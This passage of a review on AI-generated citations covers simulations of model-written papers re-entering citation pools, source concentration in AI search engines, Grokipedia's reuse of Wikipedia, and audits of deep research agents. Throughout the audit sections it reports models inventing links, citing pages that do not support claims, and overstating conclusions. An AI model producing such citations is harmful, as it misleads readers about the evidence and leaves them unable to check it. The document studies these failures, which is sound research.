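### When model-written papers join the pool

Agents that search the web will increasingly find reports by other agents. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated this by adding each round's 120 model-written papers to the pool for the next round. The pool started with 120 real papers and grew to 1,440 papers by the twelfth and last round. Panels remained random, so a citation never made a paper more likely to appear again. Four OpenAI and four Gemini models took part. The researchers left out the Claude models, which repeatedly exceeded the citation limit.

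When a real paper appeared in a panel, the chance that a model cited it rose from 33% in the first round to an average of 63% in the last, and to 92% for one model. But the average panel in the last round contained only 2.4 real papers, down from 30, so their share of all citations fell to 15.6%. This was nearly twice the 8% expected from random choice, but model-written papers still received the other 84%.

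Weaker competition explains part of the rise. At first, 30 real papers compete for ten citations. Later, two or three compete mainly with model-written papers, which the models are less likely to cite. The researchers tested this explanation by comparing panels in the same round that happened to contain different numbers of real papers. Each additional real competitor lowered a real paper's chance of citation by up to 3.1 percentage points. The effect was clear in six of the eight models and too small to distinguish from zero in the other two.

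Other changes may also have contributed. Model-written papers could carry later dates than real ones, and when models were shown papers from later rounds, they cited them less often than papers from early rounds. When real papers still made up half the pool, the models cited them at almost the same rate as the model-written ones. The preference for real papers could also reflect better quality, which the experiment did not measure separately.

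The models agreed much less on which of the new, model-written papers to cite, with citation rates correlating across models at 0.20, compared with 0.68 for real papers. Each model still concentrated its citations on certain model-written papers, but these differed between models. The shared preference seems to depend on something about the real literature, perhaps because all the models learned from it.

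This simulation shows that a generator that favors original research can still cite mostly AI text when AI text fills its search results. Each such citation puts another document between the claim and its root source. The proportions in the simulation depend on how quickly the researchers added papers, so they do not predict the future of the web.

### Popular papers in references recalled from memory

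When a model has no list to choose from, it mostly suggests work that is already highly cited. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references without searching. It suggested about 275,000, and the researchers could match 116,939 of them to real publications. About 90% of the matched works were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the proportion among the papers' own references.

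Part of this difference could come from the matching, which removes references that do not exist. A model is more likely to recall the details of a famous paper correctly, so the references that remain are mostly famous ones. Algaba and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-4o's matched references with an equal number of the most-cited references from each human list, and GPT-4o's were still cited more. The same works also recurred, as 29% of the matched references overlapped between different papers' lists, while only 9% appeared in the list of the paper for which GPT-4o had suggested them.

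*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found a similar tendency in ten models across structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The median number of citations to the works they named ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in the four fields. This gap overstates the models' bias because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and because human authors also tend to cite work that is better known than the median paper. Algaba and colleagues' comparison with human reference lists is fairer.

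Naser also measured how much the models' lists overlapped, dividing the number of titles two lists shared by the number of distinct titles in the two combined. Most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. At a score of 0.20, two lists of equal length share a third of their titles. Invented titles lower these scores because they rarely match. Naser recommends keeping references that at least three models suggest, since nearly all of these exist. This filter would remove many fabrications, but it would probably concentrate citations further on works that all the models know.

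Studies like these cannot establish why models choose popular papers. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) points out that a paper's authority and content are hard to separate in correlational data, because respected papers may also be more relevant. Alemohammad and colleagues separated content from at least the visible signs of status, but their set left out the most famous papers. A model citing from memory may therefore be biased towards both works that appeared often in its training data and certain kinds of content.

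Evidence from real authors points the other way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that authors who adopted language models cited younger and less-cited work, and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. People using Bing Chat, an early AI search tool, also found references with fewer citations. These people could search and decide which suggestions to keep, while the memory experiments removed both search and human choice. Authors who adopt such tools may also differ from those who do not. An automated report pipeline usually has search but no author choosing the references, so neither kind of study matches it exactly.

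### Fewer critical citations

Models also differ from human authors in how they use the papers they cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. They removed the sentences containing citations and asked six models to fill each gap with a new sentence and real references. The models received the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works originally cited. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences.

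A separate model judge then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting, contrasting or only mentioning the cited work. A contrasting citation may dispute a finding or name a rival method that the paper claims to improve on. Human authors wrote contrasting citations in 19% of cases, and the six models did so in 10.7% to 17.2%. Five of the six models also wrote more supporting citations than the human authors. GPT-5.1 had the highest share at 41%, compared with 21% for the human authors.

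The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of the contrasting sentences written by humans with supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of the supporting sentences with contrasting ones. For example, one paper cited research to argue that language models fail to achieve functional theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and act on it. When GPT-5.1 filled in the missing sentence, it cited a different paper and wrote that models can show abilities resembling theory of mind.

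GPT-5.1 predicted what belonged in the gap without access to the original sentence or its source, so it did not misquote the source. The surrounding text gave little sign of a disagreement, whereas the original author knew which earlier work the paper disputed. Liu and colleagues did not ask other researchers to fill the same gaps, so some of the difference may reflect missing information that would also mislead a person.

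They did test several other explanations:

- **Context:** on a sample where one third of the human citations were contrasting, GPT-5.1 wrote about 10% contrasting citations. Giving it the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract raised this only to 11%.
- **Search:** live web access left GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations at about 10% on nearly the same sample.
- **The model judge:** three people labelled 77 pairs of human and GPT-5.1 sentences. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18% and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%.

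The shift in tone seems real for this task, though its size is uncertain. The judge agreed with the human majority on 73% of original sentences, and a second model judge found even fewer contrasting citations in the models' writing.

This tendency resembles the neglect of critical papers that Greenberg found in the β amyloid literature. The measures differ, since Greenberg counted which papers authors cited, while Liu and colleagues classified how citing sentences described the cited papers. The biases could still add up, because a generator that learns from a literature with few critical citations, and then writes even fewer, would make a disputed claim look more settled than the literature did.

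The models also chose more-cited work than people did, especially in supporting citations, where the works DeepSeek-V3.2 named had about 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models chose slightly less-cited work than people did. However, the works models named in contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those people chose. A report whose contrasting citations are all to older work could miss the most recent evidence against a claim.

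These comparisons cover only references that the researchers could match to a publication database. They matched 87% of the human references, while the share for models ranged from 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a check of 100 unmatched titles each from GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, most were invented or badly garbled. Famous works are easier to recall correctly, so the matched references may exaggerate the models' preference for them. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used only the 12,556 gaps where the human author and every model had at least one matched reference, but this does not fully remove the problem. The problem affects the figures on tone less, because the judge could read the sentences without identifying the cited works.

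All six models predate the leading models of late 2026, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B date from 2024. The newer models were not clearly better in tone. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to the human share of contrasting citations, but GPT-5.1 wrote the most supporting citations.

### Citations beyond authors' social circles

Measured by co-authorship, the models cited more distant researchers than human authors did. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking those who had written a paper together between 2015 and 2024, and counted the steps between each paper's authors and the authors it cited. The average distance was 3.40 steps for human citations and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models'. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, most often when they agreed with the work, while the models did so in 0.5% to 1.6%.

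The prompts did not say who wrote the paper, so the models had no direct way to favour the writers' friends. But Algaba and colleagues did give GPT-4o the authors' names, and it still suggested fewer of those authors' own papers than they had cited themselves. Other biases may be weaker too. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, ethnicity, gender and country biases were weaker in model-generated references than in actual citations, or even slightly corrected.

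The distances cover only the citations for which Liu and colleagues could trace a connection, which were 26.5% of the human citations and 14.5% to 25.5% of the models'. Researchers with few publications were often missing. Citing a close connection is not always bias, since collaborators may be the people who know most about a narrow subject.

Models can favour colleagues' work less than human authors do and still make a corpus's citations less varied. Human authors have different colleagues, so their favouritism spreads citations over many small groups across thousands of papers. If models instead share a preference for the same well-known work, each reference list may look less biased, but the lists can overlap more.

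## Observed source concentration in AI search engines and encyclopedias

In the citation experiments, researchers chose the papers that the models could cite. A deployed AI search engine also selects what to search for and which results to read, and outsiders cannot see these steps. Auditors therefore submit many queries, collect the links in the answers and count how often each website appears. Most audits cover short answers to everyday questions, so they are only indirect evidence about research reports.

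### Large sites and a long tail

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 English queries about politics, health and the environment to four engines. Real users had typed these queries into AI search tools in 2023 and 2025. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains.

| Engine | Citations going to its top 25 domains | Domains with one or two citations | Gini |
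|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 88.4% | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 29.9% | 82.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 72.5% | 0.60 |
| Copilot | 15.6% | 86.9% | 0.49 |

With the four engines pooled, 25 domains received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia was the largest, with only 3.6%.

Source concentration varies more widely when Chinese engines are included. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten platforms in March 2026. The 20 most-cited domains received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations but 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin.

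Some platforms also cited their parent company's sites much more often than other platforms did. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations from its Doubao engine, also nearly 14 times their share elsewhere. Tencent's sites received 14.2% of Yuanbao's citations, about six times their share elsewhere. Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, supplied a fifth of Wenxin's citations and none of the other platforms' citations. An engine may rank its owner's pages higher or have access to pages that rivals cannot index, but citation counts alone don't show which explanation is correct.

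*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compares the AI summaries that appear above the two companies' search results. One domain accounted for 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's Chinese summaries, while the top domain in Google's Chinese summaries accounted for 6.6%. This difference suggests that the Chinese language alone does not explain the concentration.

Models choosing from the same supplied papers largely agreed on which to cite, but complete search platforms agree less. Liu and colleagues compared the platforms' 20 most-cited domains in pairs and found an average overlap equivalent to about seven shared domains. Using several platforms might therefore broaden a corpus's sources more than using several models with one search tool, although the additional sites could still repeat claims from the same root source.

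Concentration can also be much higher within one type of source. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 search models between March and May 2025. About 9% pointed to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

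### Why the audits' figures are not comparable

Yang's results also show that two measures of concentration can rank the same engines differently. Google's models gave a larger share of news citations to their top 20 outlets than Perplexity's did, but had a lower Gini coefficient (0.69 against 0.77). Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets and Google 881, and many of the extra outlets received only one or two citations.

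A long tail of rarely cited domains can raise the Gini even as it reduces an engine's reliance on the leading sites. Suppose an engine cites ten domains ten times each, which gives a Gini of 0. If it then cites 100 further domains once each, the first ten domains' share falls from 100% to 50% and the effective number of sources rises from 10 to about 36. The Gini still rises to 0.41, because the new domains make the counts less equal.

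The choice of queries matters too. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) reports a mean Gini of 0.715 for four engines between January and March 2026. Its 32 prompts, written in German for the Swiss market, concerned telecommunications, property sales, sporting goods and consumer electronics. Commercial questions like these may lead engines to a small group of retailers and manufacturers. The researchers also repeated the prompts daily for about six weeks, so any site that suited a prompt could collect citations repeatedly, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos submitted each query to each engine once.

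The repeated runs showed that individual answers are unstable. Schulte and colleagues compared the sources cited on consecutive days, using the overlap score that Naser applied to reference lists, and found an average of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the product category. At 0.35, two lists of equal length share about half their sources. Overlap was about as low between runs within 24 hours, so most of the variation probably came from randomness in the engines rather than changes on the web. A single answer therefore doesn't reliably show which sources an engine usually cites, even when the engine's pooled citations are concentrated.

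The number of citations per answer can also distort pooled figures. In an audit of mental health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports that the median English answer from each of three products had 10 to 12 citations. ChatGPT's mean was 32 because a few answers had far more, and those answers weigh heavily in any pooled share. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers queries about a group of competing companies, ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer, and 64% of its citations went to the companies' own websites. Gemini cited an average of ten pages, and 17% of its citations went to company sites.

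A more basic problem is that one domain can host many independent sources. PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers, received 3.3% of the citations in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit. Those citations pointed to more than 1,000 different pages, and many of the archive's papers come from unrelated research teams. Counting the archive as one source makes the evidence look more concentrated than it is.

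Counting domains can also understate concentration. The same audit counted five sections of a site called Sustainability Directory as separate domains because their addresses begin with different words, such as "climate" and "energy". Together they supplied 99 of the cited pages.

### Ordinary web search as a baseline

Web search concentrated attention on large sites long before AI search engines existed. Researchers need to run the same queries through both kinds of engine to tell whether AI increases that concentration.

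*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, with all the links on the same results pages. The study used 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google displayed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them.

| Most frequent websites | Share of AI Overview citations | Share of first-page links |
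|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 20.0% | 47.0% |
| Top 10 | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| Top 50 | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| Top 100 | 57.1% | 72.3% |

The summaries were less concentrated than the results pages at every level, and the gap was widest for the top five sites. The results pages averaged about 32 links rather than the traditional ten, so they probably include panels of videos or social media posts that favour a few large platforms. A comparison with the ten main results alone might show a smaller difference. The queries were trending searches, which are unlike research questions, and about half concerned sport.

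An earlier comparison by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found a similar pattern. They ran 55,936 queries through six AI engines, Google and Bing. Most were based on trending search terms from July and August 2025. All six AI engines had lower Gini coefficients than both traditional engines, but only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because these two cite so few sources. When an engine gives few citations, many domains appear only once, which makes the counts look more equal.

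AI engines shorten the usual list of results, but they also draw on sources outside it. In data from Zhang and colleagues, 37% of all domains appeared only in AI answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that fewer than 60% of the links in AI Overviews appeared in Google's top 100 results. This wider reach may not extend to niche subjects, which many research reports cover. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares 108 questions about popular products, companies or similar subjects with 108 about niche ones, and concludes that AI engines rely on concentrated, shared sources for the niche ones.

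### How many sources support one answer

An AI search engine can draw on many sites across thousands of queries and still base each answer on very few. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI engines cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer, while traditional engines displayed 7.3. In the extreme case of Gemini, 62% of answers cited only one site rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the credibility of news and information sources, and 41% of citations to rated sites went to Wikipedia. These answers may also have cited unrated sites, so 62% is not the proportion of answers with a single source.

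The length of a deep research report's reference list is a poor measure of how many sources its argument depends on. Suppose a report contains 60 cited statements, of which 40 cite one review and the other 20 each cite a different paper. The report lists 21 sources, but the effective number of sources is only about 2.2. Even that figure is too high if the agent cited some of the papers without relying on them.

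### AI-written pages among the cited sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked whether AI had written the cited pages. They extracted text from 19,154 of them (73%) and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram rated 3,056 pages (about 16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The researchers excluded another 283 that it rated only as possibly AI-written.

In tests, the detector made no mistakes on 200 human texts published before 2022 or on 200 texts generated by current models. It missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven news sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material.

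These errors suggest that 16% is probably too low. If Pangram misses 31% of AI-written pages and never flags human ones, the true share is about 23%. The miss rate could be higher, because the researchers counted most borderline articles as AI-written in the test but excluded the "possibly" category from the main analysis. It also assumes that AI wrote all 105 news articles, which nobody could confirm. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but that is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. If it had that rate and missed no AI-written pages, the true share would be about 15%. None of these estimates covers the pages whose text the researchers could not extract.

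The proportion of cited pages written by AI varied by engine, from about 7% for ChatGPT and 9% for Perplexity to 15% for Gemini and 28% for Copilot. Copilot's citations were also the least concentrated. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but most AI-written pages came from rarely cited sites, and the 25 most-cited domains supplied just 2.9% of those pages. An engine that spreads its citations more widely may therefore cite more AI text along with more independent sources.

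The detector doesn't measure whether a page is accurate or identify where its claims came from. It flagged 44 of the 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, and some of those may report original data in prose that the researchers polished with AI. Other flagged pages may only repeat claims from earlier pages. Both kinds count equally towards the 16%, although only the pages with original data add evidence.

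### How AI answers can become their own sources

Once engines cite AI-written pages, a feedback loop becomes possible. A model answers a question, someone publishes the answer as an article, and the model later retrieves that article as a source for the same question.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They began with web pages that real AI search products had cited for each question and had a model write ten answers from them. The model then expanded an answer into an online article without citations. In one version, this article replaced one of the original pages before the next round. In a harsher version, ten new articles replaced all the originals at once. In a third, new articles joined a growing pool and competed with the originals in a search.

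One question was about the best current streamers on the video platform Twitch. At first the ten answers named different people, and xQc appeared in half of them. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, all ten answers named exactly the same people, including xQc. Ninja, who was named often at the start, no longer appeared. Across all three versions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. Answers did not converge in control runs without self-written articles.

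Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite, also found that models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after accounting for quality. This seems to conflict with the simulation by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which models did not favour model-written papers. The results may differ because, in Druck and Smith's simulation, the model wrote each article by expanding its own answer to a question it was later asked again, so the article matched that question unusually well.

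The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the loop, because they added no new human writing and two of the three versions guaranteed that the model would receive its own articles. They do show that answers can converge without retraining. When an article's citations are removed, readers of a later report that cites it may have no way to find the original evidence.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of its articles, almost the entire site, within three days of its launch on 27 October 2025. They compared these with Wikipedia articles of the same title.

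At launch, 56% of the articles carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. These articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to the Wikipedia versions, on a measure where 1 means a complete match. The other articles averaged 0.77, and some of those also copied Wikipedia word for word. One entry without the notice, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

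More than half of Grokipedia's articles came from Wikipedia, but it cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times, or about once in every 100,000 citations. Its 100 most-cited domains received 25.2% of its citations, compared with 30.4% for Wikipedia's top 100, so by that measure its sources looked more varied than Wikipedia's despite this dependence. If a training corpus included both encyclopedias, many claims would appear twice without additional support.

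Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations went to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's.

Later versions of Grokipedia seem to take less text directly from Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles, collected in September 2026, on the subjects whose Wikipedia articles had the most edits. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. The share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated content, such as forum comments and personal blogs, was nearly five times as high on Grokipedia.

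At launch, the academic comparison had seemed to favour Grokipedia, which had 19 academic sites among its 100 most-cited domains, compared with two for Wikipedia. The two studies differ in date, sample and unit of count. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified domains, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues had a language model classify each cited work. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the newer sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Many of those books are scholarly, but a count of academic domains leaves them out.

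If other AI systems cite Grokipedia, they may pass on Wikipedia's claims under another name. Grokipedia is not among the 25 most-cited domains in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, or among the 35 that supplied the most AI-written pages, the lowest-ranked of which supplied 11 each. The four engines therefore made little or no use of it for the audit's 712 queries, though they may cite it more for other subjects.

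## Audits of whether AI citations exist and support their claims

A report can cite a wide range of good sources and still misdescribe all of them. Most audits of this problem evaluate deep research agents, whose reports resemble the documents that a synthetic corpus of cited research would contain.

### How the check works and where it fails

A typical audit has four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims.
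2. Match each claim with the sources it cites.
3. Fetch the text of each source.
4. Have a model judge decide whether the text supports the claim.

Splitting sentences into separate claims affects the score. If one of three facts in a sentence is unsupported, the whole sentence fails, but three separate claims would score two out of three. Repetition also affects the score, so *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept only one copy when several statements drew the same fact from the same page.

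Matching claims to citations is difficult because writers often put a single citation at the end of a passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the others are wrongly marked as unsupported. Matching is also difficult when reports rarely attach claims to specific sources, which is the main reason *DREAM* (2026) gives two open-source agents near-zero scores for citation integrity.

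Auditors cannot fetch a page that has disappeared or is behind a paywall. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) could not fetch about 15% of its addresses for these reasons, and excluded those sources from the calculations that needed their text. A page may also have changed since the agent read it.

The model used as a judge also makes mistakes. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a model to decide whether sources supported claims in about 80,000 cases, and compared its decisions with those of human annotators in 100 of them. The correlation was 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. Auditors can correct for a judge's known error rate, but 100 comparisons give only a rough estimate of that rate.

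### Different scores for the same answer

Even with a perfect judge, an audit's result depends on what the auditor counts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues illustrate this with an answer containing six relevant statements and five sources. One statement has no supporting source, so the unsupported share is 17%. Four of the answer's seven citations are correct, for a citation accuracy of 57%. The sources would justify ten citations, but the answer includes only four of them, for a citation thoroughness of 40%.

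They put 303 questions to nine AI search and research products, with results as of 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 concerned public debates and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The five deep research products scored as follows:

| Product | Sources listed | Sources needed | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
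| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 33.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 31.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 5.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

"Sources needed" is the share of listed sources required to support every statement that has any support. Gemini listed 33 sources per answer on average, but about 11 would have been enough.

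Both ends of the range for unsupported statements should be treated with caution. GPT-5 scored exactly 87.5% on sources needed, citation thoroughness and the share of relevant statements, and its rate of unsupported statements was 12.5%, which is 100% minus 87.5%. Separate measures averaged over hundreds of answers would rarely match this exactly, so some of the figures may be copying errors.

The Perplexity figures are hard to reconcile. Its average answer had six citations and about 30 statements, seven of them relevant. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four per answer pointed to a source that supported the statement. But if 97.5% of relevant statements had no support, only about one answer in six contained a supported relevant statement. Both figures can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant.

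### How far audits of the same products agree

Other audits from 2025 tested some of the same products. Du and colleagues used 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used requests for literature reviews on the subjects of 100 published survey papers, and GPT-4o compared the cited statements with their sources. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 queries and rated support as full, partial or none.

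| Audit | What counts as success | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Page supports the statement | 78.0% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Statement is consistent with its source | 78.9% | 72.9% | Not tested |
| Fan and colleagues | Source fully supports the claim | 71% | 55% | 56% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citation is accurate | 79.1% | 50.3% | 58.0% |

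OpenAI's scores vary little, although the product's underlying model changed from o3 to GPT-5. Perplexity has the best score in one audit and scores below 60% in two others. These differences cannot be attributed to the products alone, because the questions, dates and judges also differed. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must account for settings, model versions and definitions.

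How an audit counts partial support can alone reverse its ranking of AI systems. Fan and colleagues report an average score in which full support counts as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. The shares of partial and no support can be calculated from this average and the rate of full support. For OpenAI, 71% of claim-source pairs had full support, about 7% partial and 22% none. For Gemini, the shares were 55%, 36% and 9%. OpenAI leads if only full support counts, but Gemini leads by 91% to 78% if partial support is enough.

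The accuracy of AI citations can depend as much on the surrounding system as on the model. Li and colleagues gave o3 a search tool and a page reader, with at most five tool calls, and found that only 31% of its cited statements matched their sources. The figure was 79% for OpenAI's Deep Research, which used the same model. Li and colleagues suspect that Deep Research includes an additional writing stage.

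According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), citation quality and factual accuracy were the weakest areas in DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, and the best system scored only 65% on citation quality.

### Newer models and longer searches

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in the same research agent. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page covered the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's specific facts. A claim failed the last test if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left the judge uncertain.

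| Model | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| OSS-120B | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The other six (Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick) scored between 34% and 54% on support. Newer versions did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

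OSS-120B is apparently GPT-OSS-120B, which generated K2-Horizon's document-based texts. Its low score in the audit isn't an error rate for that corpus, because the model wrote those texts from supplied documents. In the audit it had to search the web and cite what it found, and it produced a usable cited report for only 40% of queries.

The samples may also be smaller than they appear. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 queries, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 queries per model. All the reported rates would be possible with 30 queries per model.

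A further experiment varied the maximum number of tool calls, which limits how much an agent can search and read. With GPT-5.4, the share of supported claims fell from 79% at two calls to 46% at ten and 17% at 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% at two calls to 58% at 150. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because a model with more material is more likely to mix up which information came from which source. The reports may also have changed in content, since an agent that has searched more can make more specific claims, which are harder to support. A report written after two calls also has few citations, so the starting figures are probably imprecise. The experiment shows that longer searches can lower citation accuracy in this agent, but it does not establish why.

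Tests of models from later in 2026 use a stricter standard. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared each report's main conclusions with all the documents the report cited. For each conclusion, one agent looked for supporting evidence and another looked for evidence that qualified or contradicted it. A judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant a material overstatement.

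| System | Materially overstated conclusions, across four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These rates cannot be compared directly with the earlier support rates, because a sentence can match its cited page even when the conclusion drawn from twenty pages ignores half of them. The differences between systems are large, but they partly depend on how the judge weighs conflicting evidence.

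Singha Roy and colleagues conclude that limited reading contributes to overstatement, but Luna, which opened only 19% of the pages it cited, had one of the lowest overstatement rates. They also found that systems citing more documents tended to overstate more, but within each system the number of documents made almost no difference. This gives little support to a general rule that each additional source makes a report less accurate. No comparable audit of the leading models released since then appears to have been published.

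### Dead and invented links

A working link is necessary, but it doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, yet fewer than half of its claims had support. Broken links still matter because a dead link leaves readers unable to check the claim, and an invented one may mean that the model never had a source.

Rao and colleagues checked about 23,000 links in ten systems' saved answers to the DeepResearch Bench questions. They counted a link as dead if it returned an error or timed out, but not if the site refused access, since many publishers block automated requests. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. A copy there showed that the page had once existed, and they classified links with no copy as invented.

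Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. OpenAI Deep Research had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. For four OpenAI search models, including GPT-4.1, no dead link had an archived copy, which suggests the models generated the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

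The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight search models, so the higher combined rate reflects Gemini more than deep research agents in general.

Gaps in the archive can raise the rates of invented links that Rao and colleagues describe as lower bounds. The archive never captured some real pages, and each of those counts as invented once it goes offline.

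They also tested newer models on 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the links each model gave, 4.2% were dead for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Many of these errors are easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that checks links and had them answer 435 of the questions again. Before correction, 4.9% to 16.0% of links were dead. Afterwards, the share classified as dead or probably invented was 0.5% for Claude, 0.7% for Gemini and 2.4% for GPT-5.1. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocked requests. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had rejected.

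### Where errors enter a pipeline

An audit of finished reports doesn't show which part of a system caused an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes or assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that drafts an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the chapters.

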